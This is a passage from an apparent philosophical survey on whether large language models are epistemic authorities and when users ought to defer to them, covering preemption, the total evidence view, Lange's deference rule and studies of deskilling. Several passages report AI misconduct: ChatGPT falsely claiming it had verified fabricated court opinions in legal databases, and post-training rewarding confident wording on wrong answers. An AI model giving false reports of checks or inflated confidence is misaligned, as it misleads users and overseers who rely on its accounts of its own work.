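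A language model would still lack one thing that *Credible LLMs* (2025) requires of a credible expert. The expert must be truthful as well as knowledgeable, and the paper explains truthfulness as a motivation directed at truth. This motivation matters most in cases that nobody has tested. A pharmacist who wants to get things right will look up an unfamiliar drug, while a model's record on common drugs is weak evidence of how it will do on a rare one. The model's user needs a substitute that doesn't depend on motives, such as tests on rare drugs or a model that reliably declines to answer when it doesn't know enough.

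### Accuracy without understanding

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, respond to scholars who argue that a highly accurate AI system deserves authority over people, who would then be obliged to rely on its predictions. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the knower. They hold that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that the systems don't show.

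How much it matters whether a source understands its subject depends on what the person wants to know. If they only want to know whether two drugs are safe together, understanding matters only to the extent that it makes the answer more likely to be right. If they want to know why the drugs interact, a bare "yes" or "no" doesn't help, even if it is always correct. But a language model can also produce an explanation, and a reader may learn from it whether or not the model understood anything, just as a student can learn a proof from a book.

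The distinction between expertise and authority also narrows the dispute with Hauswald. *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, says that AI systems cannot be experts but can hold "weak authority in certain contexts". A model might be an authority for an adult without being an expert, as a parent is for a child learning algebra.

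Ferrario and colleagues argue that when a person successfully appropriates an AI system, the two form a *hybrid* agent that can be both an expert and an authority, and that people should have this agent in mind when they discuss trust in AI. This account fits a radiologist who knows when her software tends to fail, but it fits less well when the person understands neither the subject nor the software.

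Adding a person can also reduce accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its user reverses 20 of its answers roughly at random. On average, the user will spoil 18 right answers and fix two wrong ones, so the pair gets only 74 right. The argument therefore depends heavily on the word "successfully", because the hybrid is a better authority than the model alone only if the person can tell which answers to change.

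### Who answers for the answer?

Mizrahi's second argument is that if language models cannot take responsibility for their outputs, and nobody can hold them to account, then people shouldn't treat them as epistemic authorities. Philosophers have long worried about a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and nobody is properly to blame. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow et al. (2025) similarly argue that the reasoning behind this worry leads to a "testimony gap". On their view, a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them.

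Suppose a hospital tests a model, finds that it answers 99% of questions about drug interactions correctly, and takes responsibility for the model's answers to patients. A website offers the same model but disclaims all responsibility. On this view, the model's answer can justify the hospital patient's belief but not the website visitor's, even though it is equally likely to be true in both places. That is hard to accept if justification is about having good reason to think something is true.

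Requiring accountability makes more sense if justification includes being able to refer a challenge to somebody else. A patient who takes a doctor's word can tell a doubter to ask the doctor. The visitor to the website has nobody to refer a doubter to, but could point to the hospital's test results if they knew of them. They would then be treating the answer as evidence, much like a laboratory reading, rather than taking anyone's word. Accountability therefore seems to be a condition of one kind of authority, in which a speaker vouches for a claim. A source can be better placed to know than the person asking without being accountable.

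People could also meet the condition on a model's behalf. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) proposes passing questions of trust and responsibility back to the people and institutions behind the technology. He quotes the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who says that when a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, never the computer.

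The difficulty is that many people are involved, and none of them wrote the sentence that turned out to be false. Some choose the training text, others rate answers, a company sells the product and a user words the question. Philosophers call this the problem of "many hands", and Freiman leaves it for later work. Sparrow et al. warn that the use of AI may keep people from attributing testimony to the human beings who gave it, and may also lead them to hold individuals responsible for claims that those individuals never asserted.

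The argument from accountability probably describes most chatbots correctly at present. But a new law or contract could change that without changing the chatbots' answers. It would be odd if a change to its terms of service could make a model better placed to answer medical questions.

### Witness or instrument?

Most theories of testimony exclude machines. Freiman traces this to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to tell somebody something. Others must be able to judge the testifier as a rational and responsible agent. And the testifier must be the kind of thing people can trust, which for many philosophers means that it can betray them and not just disappoint them. Elizabeth Fricker accordingly calls the automated announcements at a railway station "fake testimony", but she adds that a traveller who learns that a machine made the announcement can go on believing it.

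Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, press on that last point. An announcement over an airport loudspeaker has the same function and sounds the same whether an employee or a computer makes it, and passengers learn from it for the same reason. They call the machine's version *quasi-testimony*. Freiman later proposed *AI-testimony*, which has three conditions:

- the output states a proposition, or people can infer one from it
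- an AI system generated it, and an algorithm delivered it without another person's direct involvement
- the person receiving it experiences it much as they would experience human testimony

A chatbot's answer qualifies as AI-testimony. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't, and neither does a text message read aloud by a phone, because a person composed the words. If the proposition in the chatbot's answer is also true, Freiman says, the person gains knowledge by AI-testimony.

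This final step is too generous, because none of the conditions requires the system to be reliable. A model that correctly guesses somebody's birthday would meet all of them, but the user would have been lucky and would hardly *know* the date. The concept identifies a class of outputs that deserves study, but it doesn't show which of them to believe.

Bell objects more broadly to attempts to revise the concepts of testimony and authority. Someone who has to choose between two AI systems that disagree about an unfamiliar subject isn't helped by learning that both count as authorities under a new definition. New definitions can also leave out interesting cases. Bell imagines a student who has several chatbots write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands in the best one. The professor sees that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. Because a person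 selected the essay, it may not count as AI-testimony.

Bell instead proposes keeping the human concepts unchanged and treating an AI system *as if* it were a human testifier, just as chemists use balls and sticks to represent atoms and bonds. A conclusion about people carries over to the system under three conditions, which Bell adapts from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The system must share certain features with the human testifier, those features must be what makes the conclusion true of people, and there must be no known difference between person and machine that would prevent the conclusion from carrying over.

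Bell applies this to the choice between two systems. Laypeople choosing between two human experts can consider each one's track record, whether other experts agree, and whether either has an interest in the answer. These matter because they are evidence of who is likely to be right, so Bell expects them to matter for AI systems too.

Track records carry over well from people to language models as evidence of authority, but agreement is more doubtful. If two sources are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 75%. Two doctors may have been to different schools and seen different patients, whereas two language models may have learned from much the same text. Bell lists training data among the differences between machines and people, and this difference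 seems to interfere with treating agreement as evidence.

Tone is another such case. Bell pairs an expert's assertion with an output marked as highly confident. But post-training can reward confident wording even when an answer is wrong, and people go through nothing quite like this training. Bell's method can account for this because it allows adjustments to the imaginary human. For a medical chatbot with a flat manner, Bell suggests imagining a doctor who lacks the usual emotional responses. One could similarly imagine a doctor whose pay depends on patients' ratings. Most people would be wary of that doctor's confident tone, and the comparison suggests being equally wary of the chatbot's.

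Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, doubts that models testify even in a modified sense. Almotahari argues that to assert something, a speaker must be able to cooperate, which involves taking the listener's aims into account out of a kind of respect. Respect within a joint activity demands respect in return, and anyone who withholds it is "mooching". People owe language models no such respect, the argument goes, so the models cannot have been showing any, and therefore they neither cooperate nor assert. The weak point is the claim that people don't owe models this respect, since someone who thinks a model really does take their aims into account has little reason to accept it.

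Even if the argument succeeds, models can still be useful sources. Almotahari uses the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between *informants*, who tell people things, and *indicators*, from which people can infer things. A model might be an indicator, like a reliable clock. Almotahari suggests that some animal signals might be a better comparison, because they don't clearly belong to either category.

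The categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not exclude each other. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to Boisseau, who rejects the analogy between AI systems and human experts. They say the analogy was meant only to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also regard AI as a new kind of case to which both categories can apply. This seems right for language models. A model has a measurable error rate and doesn't vouch for anything, like an instrument, but it can also answer a new question and explain the answer, as an expert can.

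Bell suspects that there may be no fact of the matter about what an epistemic authority is, because philosophers made the category for their own purposes. If so, the best definition depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how much weight an answer deserves needs to know whether the source is substantially better placed to answer than they are. By that standard, the model in the painkiller example is an authority for a user who knows no pharmacology, but not for a pharmacist who is right more often than it is. A model on its own is not enough for someone who also wants the source to vouch for its claims.

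### A misread gauge or a false claim to standing

If a language model is an instrument, authority overreach resembles a calibration error rather than a lie. The model's wording about the painkiller suggests 95% confidence where its record supports 75%, much as bathroom scales might read three kilograms too high. The owner of the scales can have them adjusted or subtract three. Similarly, a developer could correct the model's wording, or users could learn to discount it. But discounting works only if the error is steady. A model that sounds 20 points too sure about drugs but is accurate about arithmetic needs a different correction for each subject, and few users would know how much to subtract.

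If a model is an authority in the fuller sense, overreach is a false claim to standing, as when somebody without a licence gives medical advice in a white coat. This is wrong even if the advice is good, and slightly lowering the adviser's confidence doesn't correct it. The adviser has to drop the claim, and somebody should answer for it. If Mizrahi is right that a model cannot answer for such a claim, a person or a company has to.

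A case that Magnus describes involves both problems. In 2023, a judge fined two lawyers for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. When one of them asked ChatGPT if the opinions were real, it said it had confirmed this in legal databases, which it could not access. The reply was much too confident. It also included a false report of a check, which a lawyer might have believed even after learning to discount ChatGPT's confidence.

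## When should a person defer to a language model?

A person who accepts that a model is better placed than they are to judge a question still has to decide what to do with their own opinion. Suppose someone suspects that a new painkiller is unsafe with their blood thinner because a relative once had trouble with a similar combination. They ask a model, and its answer is that the combination is safe. They could set their suspicion aside and accept the answer, a policy philosophers call preemption. Or they could treat the answer as strong evidence that the combination is safe and the relative's experience as weak evidence that it isn't, which philosophers call the total evidence view. Philosophers developed both policies with human authorities in mind.

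### Replacing one's reasons or adding to them

The idea of preemption comes from political philosophy. Joseph Raz argued that a political authority's commands give people reasons that preempt people's own reasons, and Linda Zagzebski extended the idea to belief. In a passage that Jäger quotes, she says that an authority's belief is a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where *p* is the claim in question. On the natural reading, people keep their old reasons but no longer base the belief on them.

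One defense of preemption, from Arnon Keren, is based on trust. He argues that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard against false beliefs, and that a listener who still weighs their own reasons has not done so. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees, so a listener can lower their guard only partly.

Constantin and Grundmann compare an authority's verdict to evidence that discredits other evidence. In *Preemptive Authority* (2021), Grundmann gives the example of widgets that look red. If a trustworthy colleague says a red lamp is shining on them, their red look stops counting as evidence of their colour, however vivid it is. Similarly, a layperson who hears an expert's verdict should realise that the expert has probably already considered the layperson's evidence and assessed it better. Adding that evidence to the verdict would count it twice or give it the wrong weight. Grundmann's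 book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking* (2026) defends preemption against its ten most common challenges.

Jennifer Lackey, Katherine Dormandy and Jäger favour the total evidence view. Lackey thinks preemption is never the right response. Jäger and Dormandy accept preemption in some circumstances, for instance when a person is clueless about a subject and knows that the authority is highly reliable.

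The main argument for preemption is the *track-record argument*, which Zagzebski takes from Raz. Suppose a user and a model answer 100 yes-or-no questions on which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The user is right 60% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 42 questions, and the model will be right on 36 of those. A user who always follows the model gets 90 questions right. A user who instead takes their own side in 14 of the disagreements, chosen more or less at random, gains two right answers but loses 12, and so gets 80 right.

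This shows that the user should always adopt the model's verdict, but not that they should stop weighing reasons. The model's verdict favours its answer by nine to one, while the user's opinion favours theirs by only three to two. Someone who weighed the two correctly would therefore follow the model every time and also get 90 right. The argument supports preemption only for people who give their own opinion too much weight. There may be many such people, and for them preemption could be a good rule of thumb.

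### What a weaker opinion still adds

In this example, the two views recommend the same answers but different degrees of confidence.

| | Questions | Model right | Confidence the model's answer deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and model agree | 58 | 54 | 93% |
| User and model disagree | 42 | 36 | 86% |

A user who preempts is 90% confident in every case. That is correct on average, but slightly too low when the user and the model agree and slightly too high when they disagree. The difference can affect decisions such as whether to call a pharmacist. At 90% confidence, a call is worth making only if the harm from an error would be more than ten times the trouble of calling. The correct threshold is about 14 times when the user and the model agree, and seven times when they disagree. A user who preempts therefore makes some unnecessary calls in cases of agreement and skips some worthwhile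 ones in cases of disagreement, but only when the harm is between seven and about 14 times the trouble of calling.

Dormandy argues that if an authority's word and a person's own reason both support a claim, and the two are independent and don't undermine each other, they support it better together than the authority's word does alone. Preemptionists answer that this counts the same evidence twice. Both can be right, since they have different cases in mind. The figures of 93% and 86% assume that the user's opinion contains information that the model's answer doesn't. If the answer already reflects everything the opinion is based on, the opinion adds nothing, and 90% is correct whether or not the user agrees. Grundmann himself limits preemption to reasons that the layperson has no grounds to think the expert has missed, though he regards exceptions as unusual.

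This may be true with human experts, since a doctor, for example, examines the patient and asks about other illnesses. But a chatbot often knows little about a user's situation beyond what the user has typed, and a user who doesn't realise that their kidney disease is relevant won't mention it. When people ask about their own circumstances, they probably normally have evidence that the model lacks, so preemption often fails to apply on Grundmann's own terms.

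Jäger tells a story about the philosopher Bocheński, who, while training as a pilot, calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, said that 5,500 feet was enough, told him to go another way and set off without explaining. Bocheński followed, not knowing whether the instructor had considered his reasons. A chatbot's user can do better by typing in the calculations and asking again. This is usually wiser than weighing the new evidence alone, because the chatbot, as the better judge, can then weigh it.

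Pushing back on a model's answers helps only if the model changes them for good reasons. Alnasser and colleagues note that earlier research on deference to AI did not address how models behave when users push back. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the user objects to every answer. The model gives way on eight of its ten wrong answers and on 18 of its 90 right ones. Although it is four times as likely to give way when it is wrong, 18 of the 26 answers it abandons were right.

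A user should reject the model's verdict only if they have an unusually strong reason in a particular case. Suppose the user's accuracy varies across the 100 questions, though they score 60% overall. On ten questions they have excellent evidence and are right 96% of the time, and on the other 90 they are right 56% of the time. If they follow their own judgment on those ten and the model on the rest, they will average 90.6 right answers, compared with 90 if they always follow the model. But if they feel just as sure about another ten questions on which they have no special evidence, and trust themselves on those too, their score falls to 87.2. Under preemption, the user gives up a small gain to avoid a larger and quite likely loss.

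The example also assumes that the two answers start out equally likely, which isn't always true. Critics of preemption often cite a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills. Suppose the chance that such a dose is right is one in a million before anyone asks. If a source that is right 99% of the time recommends it, the chance rises to only about one in 10,000, and the patient should refuse. Grundmann replies that a claim can seem absurd and still be true. Adding 12 metres to a rope that fits tightly around the equator would raise it about 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, which most people find incredible. He thinks laypeople may reject an expert's claim for reasons from outside the expert's field, such as disagreement among experts or a plain logical mistake, but not just because it seems false to them. On the total evidence view, people should still believe a mathematician about the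 rope, because their intuitions about very large circles are poor evidence, unlike their knowledge of how many pills people normally take.

### When the model is reliable only in places

So far we have assumed that the model is equally reliable on every question. Suppose instead that half of a user's questions are about subject A and half are about subject B. The model is right 95% of the time in A and 55% in B, while the user is right 70% of the time in both.

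| Policy | Right in A | Right in B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defer | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| Never defer | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Defer only in A | 95% | 70% | 82.5% |

Because the model has the better overall record, a user who looks only at the average will always defer, and will do worse than someone who knows where the model is weak. But the user has to be fairly good at telling the subjects apart. If they sort a proportion *s* of the questions correctly in each subject and defer whenever they think a question belongs to A, their overall accuracy is 62.5% plus 20% times *s*. This beats the 75% they would get by always deferring only if *s* is above 62.5%. Someone who sorts by tossing a coin gets 72.5%.

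A user who can't tell the subjects apart can still learn from comparing their own opinion with the model's answer. If their errors and the model's are independent within each subject, they will disagree on 32% of the questions in A and 48% of those in B, so a disagreement makes it more likely that the question belongs to B. The model's answer is 87.5% likely to be right when the two agree and only 56% likely when they disagree. A user who preempts has 75% confidence in both cases, so the error in their confidence is much larger than it was when the model was uniformly reliable.

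Real models don't come with a list of the subjects they are weak in. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 short tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try. Their estimated chance of solving all four tasks in a family four times in a row, which takes 16 right answers, averaged 86%.

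The lower figure matters to someone who wants to hand a whole type of task to a model and stop checking. It doesn't mean that a single answer is only 86% reliable. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give 16 right answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The measured figures are higher because the errors are concentrated on particular tasks, which the model tends to get wrong repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18, scored 97.8% on one try. With four tries and credit for any right answer, it scored only 97.9%, so asking it the same question again would have exposed hardly any of its mistakes.

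A model can fail one question and correctly answer another that looks similar, so its failures don't group the way a user would expect. A model that failed one task was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other tasks in the same family. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants together produced only 11 wrong answers out of more than 300.

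These results exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had failed. The tasks also don't test specialist knowledge such as pharmacology. But the results do show that an average score can mislead. Even on these tasks, the best models did better overall than people working without tools, who got 90.8% of the original tasks right, but people and models had trouble with different things. In the larger pool of candidate tasks, people did worst at mathematics and rule-following and best at vision, while the models did best at mathematics and worst at vision. Users can catch some vision errors, such as a miscount of the mugs in a photograph, by looking for themselves.

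Constantin and Grundmann discuss a similar case in which an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear night and sees nothing. Constantin and Grundmann say that the question then falls outside the astronomer's domain, because the layperson's way of answering it is at least as good as the astronomer's. Jäger objects that the astronomer would also lose their authority if the layperson did see the comet, even though the prediction would have been correct. On either account, the layperson may rely on what they see.

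### Lange's objections to preempting for AI

Lange applies the debate to AI systems in general, including chatbots, medical scanners and trading software. He grants that preemption is especially appealing with AI, since some systems are very accurate, never tire and have no career to protect. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption are stronger when applied to AI.

A layperson may know something that an expert has overlooked. Lange predicts that an AI system's good record will lead users to assume it has already considered their reasons, which he calls an infallibility bias, but he offers no measurements of it. The bias would also affect people who accept the total evidence view, since anyone who wrongly assumes that a system has considered their reasons will give those reasons too little weight.

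Another objection, from Lackey, is that people who grow up among extremists tend to choose extremists as their authorities, and cannot correct the mistake if they then set aside their own reasons. Jäger answers that a fanatic is no better placed than his followers and so isn't an authority, although this doesn't help the followers much in practice. Lange argues that AI makes this mistake harder to notice because it shapes what people see and gives no signs of failure, such as hesitation, self-doubt or reasoning that others can inspect.

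This fits an algorithm that selects news better than it fits a chatbot, which can hedge and explain itself. But a chatbot's hedges are an unreliable warning. In Kelly and colleagues' test, 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. (A language model did this labelling, and a second one found somewhat fewer hedges.) The researchers didn't label the right answers, so these figures don't show whether hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. The total evidence view doesn't fully escape Lackey's trap either, because someone who gets most of their beliefs from one source will find that their total evidence supports that source.

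The third objection is that preemption makes people give up good reasons and get none in return. A doctor who defers to scanning software that outputs only a diagnosis stops relying on their own medical reasoning and has no other reasoning to replace it. This objection applies less to language models, because they usually give reasons that a user can examine.

### Can a user apply Lange's rule?

In place of preemption, Lange proposes a version of the total evidence view. A user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

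- the question lies outside the domain in which somebody has validated the system
- there is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees
- the user has independent reasons that the system has plausibly not considered

"Otherwise", the rule ends, the user defers.

The rule would work well if users could apply it perfectly. In the example of subjects A and B, they would defer only in A and get 82.5%. But a layperson may not be able to recognise the four situations.

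It is hard to tell when a question falls outside the domain where a chatbot is reliable, because a chatbot will attempt almost anything. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) argues that even with human experts, authority is harder to identify than expertise. Expertise covers a whole field, but an expert's authority on a particular question depends on how well founded their belief about that question is. The family of spatial puzzles is an extreme case, since a user who had seen a model solve three of the variants would have had good reason to trust it on the fourth. Users can recognise some broad boundaries, such as the one between questions about pharmacology and questions about what is in a photograph, and the example suggests that rough sorting is worthwhile if it is right more than about 60% of the time.

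Evidence of errors builds up slowly. If a model is wrong 3% of the time, a user who carefully checks 20 of its answers has a 54% chance of finding no mistake. Most users check fewer and seldom find out later which answers were wrong. Bias is even harder to detect if it affects only a few answers. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021) raises the worry that an expert may exploit the people who defer to them. A model that was accurate about most medicines but favoured its developer's products would still have an excellent record. An organisation that tests thousands of answers could find such patterns, so this part of the rule makes more sense for testers than for individual users.

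A user can look for a conflicting authority in seconds by asking a second model. But the user has to know that the second model is comparably reliable, and agreement between models is weak reassurance when 15 out of 18 can fail the same puzzle. If the models disagree, the user is left to choose between them, and Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public isn't equipped to settle disagreements between experts. Lange's rule requires the user only to hold back, not to settle the disagreement, but someone who has to decide tonight whether to take the painkiller needs more guidance.

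Users are best placed to recognise when they have evidence the model lacks, because they know what they have told it. But they may not know which omitted details matter. Someone asking about taking a painkiller with a blood thinner can partly address this by asking the model what other information would affect its answer.

### Does "otherwise, defer" bring preemption back?

Lange's exceptions closely resemble the limits Grundmann places on preemption. Grundmann also exempts claims outside the expert's domain and evidence the expert hasn't considered, and he lets laypeople consider disagreement among experts. He adds an exception for questions on which the same evidence supports more than one reasonable answer. Outside these cases, Grundmann and Lange both tell the layperson to defer.

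Whether the two views still differ depends on what "defer" means. Lange defines the total evidence view as treating an AI system's output as one reason among others, but his rule is about whether to believe a claim or its opposite and doesn't mention confidence. If the user is right 60% of the time, the model is right 90% of the time, and none of the exceptions applies, the rule tells the user to adopt the model's answer, which both views recommend. If "defer" also means being 90% confident whether or not the user's own answer matches the model's, the rule is a form of preemption. If the user may instead be 93% confident when the answers match and 86% confident when they don't, it remains a total evidence view. The second reading fits Lange's definition better.

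The case of the 4,000 pills is a bigger problem for Lange, because none of his four exceptions clearly applies. The question is medical, a single strange answer isn't a recurring error, the patient may have nobody else to ask, and the model presumably has information about how many pills people normally take. Under the rule, then, the patient should defer. A total evidence view should be able to avoid this result, since it lets patients count their own strong reasons even when the authority has access to the same facts. Lange could add a fifth exception for answers that the user has very strong grounds to think false. This would bring back the risk of users being confident where they shouldn't be, but without it the rule loses one of the main advantages of the total evidence view it is based on.

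Lange says that few current AI systems easily meet his standard for an authority, which includes sustained accuracy in a domain, continuing checks on reliability and some way for users to detect problems. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest. Under that standard, the rule "Otherwise, defer" would rarely apply to a general-purpose chatbot. But a user who is right 60% of the time gets 30 fewer answers right per 100 questions by ignoring a model that is right 90% of the time, whether or not anyone has certified the model.

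The user is better off giving partial weight to an uncertified model's output. Lange (2026) takes a similar approach in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, where the weight given to a chatbot's output depends on context and is proportional to the chatbot's demonstrated reliability. A user can then follow a chatbot on a question about common drugs, be less confident if they have reason to disagree, and call a pharmacist when an error would be serious enough. Lange leaves open whether people can keep this up, since those who talk to a chatbot for a long time tend to treat it as a person, and their deference may become more like trust.

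## Is deference a problem when the model is right?

Suppose a model correctly tells someone that a new painkiller is safe with their blood thinner, and they take its word for it. Lange and Grundmann argue mainly about which policy leaves people with more true beliefs, and by that standard nothing has gone wrong. Some philosophers think the person may still have lost something, and that the loss becomes serious if everyone defers in this way.

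### Being right and knowing why

Under Alvin Goldman's theory of *reliabilism*, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't know how the process works. *Reflective justification* also requires the believer to grasp why the belief is true. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, illustrates the difference with the proof that transfinite (roughly, infinite) numbers exist. One person accepts the result because mathematical proofs are reliable, while another works through the steps. Both are right, but only the second has reflective justification. Hila argues that language models have no access to the reasons behind what they produce, so someone who simply accepts their output gets reliabilist justification at most.

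Hila doesn't expect anyone to have reflective justification for everything. Commuters rely on engineers when they cross a bridge, and engineers rely on equations that other people derived. Hila thinks this works because people understand the reasons within their own field and check how reliable their sources are outside it. A reliable model weakens the incentive to understand one's own field. An engineer who can get the correct answer in seconds has less reason to work out why it is correct, and a student has less reason to learn the subject. If enough people respond this way, society may keep its true beliefs for a while, but fewer people will be able to justify, correct or add to them. Hila thinks the models would eventually get worse too, because they learn from what people have reasoned out, though this might give people a new incentive to think for themselves.

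Part of this argument is out of date. In 2024, Hila described models as passing on information that people had already justified. But the mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 include solutions to open problems, which models could not have taken from people. Models are therefore less likely to run out of material, at least in mathematics, but there can now be proved results that no person understands.

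### Control over one's beliefs

Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is concerned with a different loss, that of *epistemic agency*, the control people have over forming and revising their beliefs. Coeckelbergh's main example is Claire, who grew up in a racist environment and is trying to give up the belief that white people are superior. AI could make this harder in three ways. Someone might use it to target her with propaganda, social media might show her only people who share the belief, and AI might give her statistics when she needs to know about causes. She remains free to change her mind, but keeping the old belief takes less effort. Coeckelbergh calls the general tendency "epistemic laziness".

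Of the three problems, the one with statistics is the most relevant to correct answers. An AI system might truthfully report that skin colour and success are correlated in Claire's society, and she might wrongly take this as support for her belief. A model can therefore make a true statement and still mislead someone about what they wanted to know.

The other two don't show that deferring to a correct chatbot reduces anyone's agency. If Claire asks a chatbot about her belief, learns that there is no scientific evidence for it and drops it, she has done what she set out to do. Choosing whom to trust is one way of controlling what one believes. The worry is more plausible if she would have accepted the opposite answer just as readily. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives some reason to take this seriously. Participants believed less misinformation after talking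 to an AI, but they gained no lasting skill at spotting it. Their unaided ability to recognise fake items declined, while their ability to recognise real ones stayed about the same.

### Why people should often defer anyway

Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that nobody has the time, ability or resources to master every subject. Few people fault a patient who takes a doctor's word without understanding the pharmacology, or a reader who takes a date from an encyclopedia without confirming it in the archives.

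Understanding also takes time. Suppose someone has ten hours a week to look into questions and needs five hours to understand one well enough to judge it. They can investigate two questions a week and must defer or guess on the rest. If they insist on understanding their phone contract, they have less time to understand their child's illness. Deferring on some questions can therefore help a person understand more about the things that matter most to them.

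Refusing to defer can also hurt other people. A doctor who ignores a more accurate model to rely on reasons they understand will give more patients wrong answers. Most patients would object to a higher risk of a wrong answer for the sake of their doctor's reflective justification. Models can also make people less dependent on human experts. Marchal and colleagues suggest that a model could explain a doctor's or lawyer's jargon, look for conflicts of interest and propose questions to ask.

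This reply works well for individuals but less well for a whole society. A patient can safely defer to a doctor partly because the doctor hasn't simply deferred to someone else. If doctors, researchers and people who write reference works all rely on the same models, too few people may be left who can tell when the models are wrong. Lange's rule for when to defer has the same problem, since it depends on somebody validating the system and noticing its errors.

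How serious a problem deference is depends on what people lose, and critics often treat as one several losses that can occur separately. A pharmacist may understand why two drugs interact but be so out of practice that they miss a dangerous prescription. Members of a profession can keep both their understanding and their skills and still all make the same mistakes if they consult the same model first.

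### Loss of understanding

To show that deference reduces understanding, researchers need to randomly give some people a model, then test whether everyone can explain or use what they worked on. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar Python library. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write full, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding bugs. The group with the assistant scored 17% lower and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

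How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and identified six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But only 26 people had the assistant, so the groups were tiny. Participants also chose their own way of working, and more curious programmers may both ask for explanations and do better on quizzes. The experiment also shows only that people learned less about something new, not that they lost an understanding they already had.

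### Loss of the ability to check

Deferring to a model when it is right may still be a problem, because people who don't practice checking its answers may lose the ability to do so, which they need when it is wrong. The best evidence would come from testing how well people catch errors unaided, before and after months of relying on a model, and comparing them with similar people who hadn't used one.

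Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested a much shorter version of this. Their assistant, based on GPT-5, had the correct solution to every problem in its instructions, so users could get the right answer just by asking. In one experiment, 585 people did three easy fraction problems, then 11 more with or without the assistant, then three on their own. On the last three, people who had used the assistant got 71% right and the others got 77%. Assistant users who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65%, and those who said they had asked for hints or clarifications got 76%, though again they chose how to use it. An earlier experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the way the researchers excluded participants probably exaggerated it.

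A session of about 15 minutes is unlikely to make anyone forget how fractions work. The participants had missed some practice, and some may have become less willing to make an effort, especially as their pay didn't depend on getting answers right. The test also measured how well they solved problems, not how well they noticed mistakes in someone else's solution. The study is good evidence that correct help can reduce unaided performance in the short run, but weak evidence that experts will lose their skills.

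The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, discuss a study of clinics that introduced image-recognition software to help find them. After the software was introduced, the adenoma detection rate in procedures done without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that the study covered only 19 doctors, that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that neither the number of adenomas found per procedure nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

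Gan and Gan also show how skills could decline without anyone being lazy or careless. In their mathematical model, an organisation pays for its staff to practise finding errors, and an automated checker finds errors too. The better the checker, the less the staff's skill adds while the checker is working, so the organisation pays for less practice. In one illustration, replacing a mediocre checker with an excellent one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3%. But when the checker first breaks down, staff who had the excellent one catch only 21.5% of errors, compared with 75% for staff who had the mediocre one.

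The excellent checker may still be worth having. Even if detection stayed at 21.5% throughout every breakdown, the organisation would catch more errors overall with it unless it was down more than about 19% of the time. In the illustration, staff also regain much of their lost ability to detect errors once they start practising again. The case for the checker is weaker if the worst errors tend to occur during breakdowns, or if it fails without anyone noticing.

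Organisations can also rely on automation and still require their staff to practise. Gan and Gan cite American rules that require a nuclear reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to stay on active status, and an airline pilot to have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days.

### Loss of independent errors

Deferring to a model that was always right would introduce no errors. If the model is only usually right, deference can make each person more accurate but the group less accurate. Suppose 101 people vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all follow a model that is right 90% of the time, the majority will be right only 90% of the time, because everyone is wrong whenever the model is.

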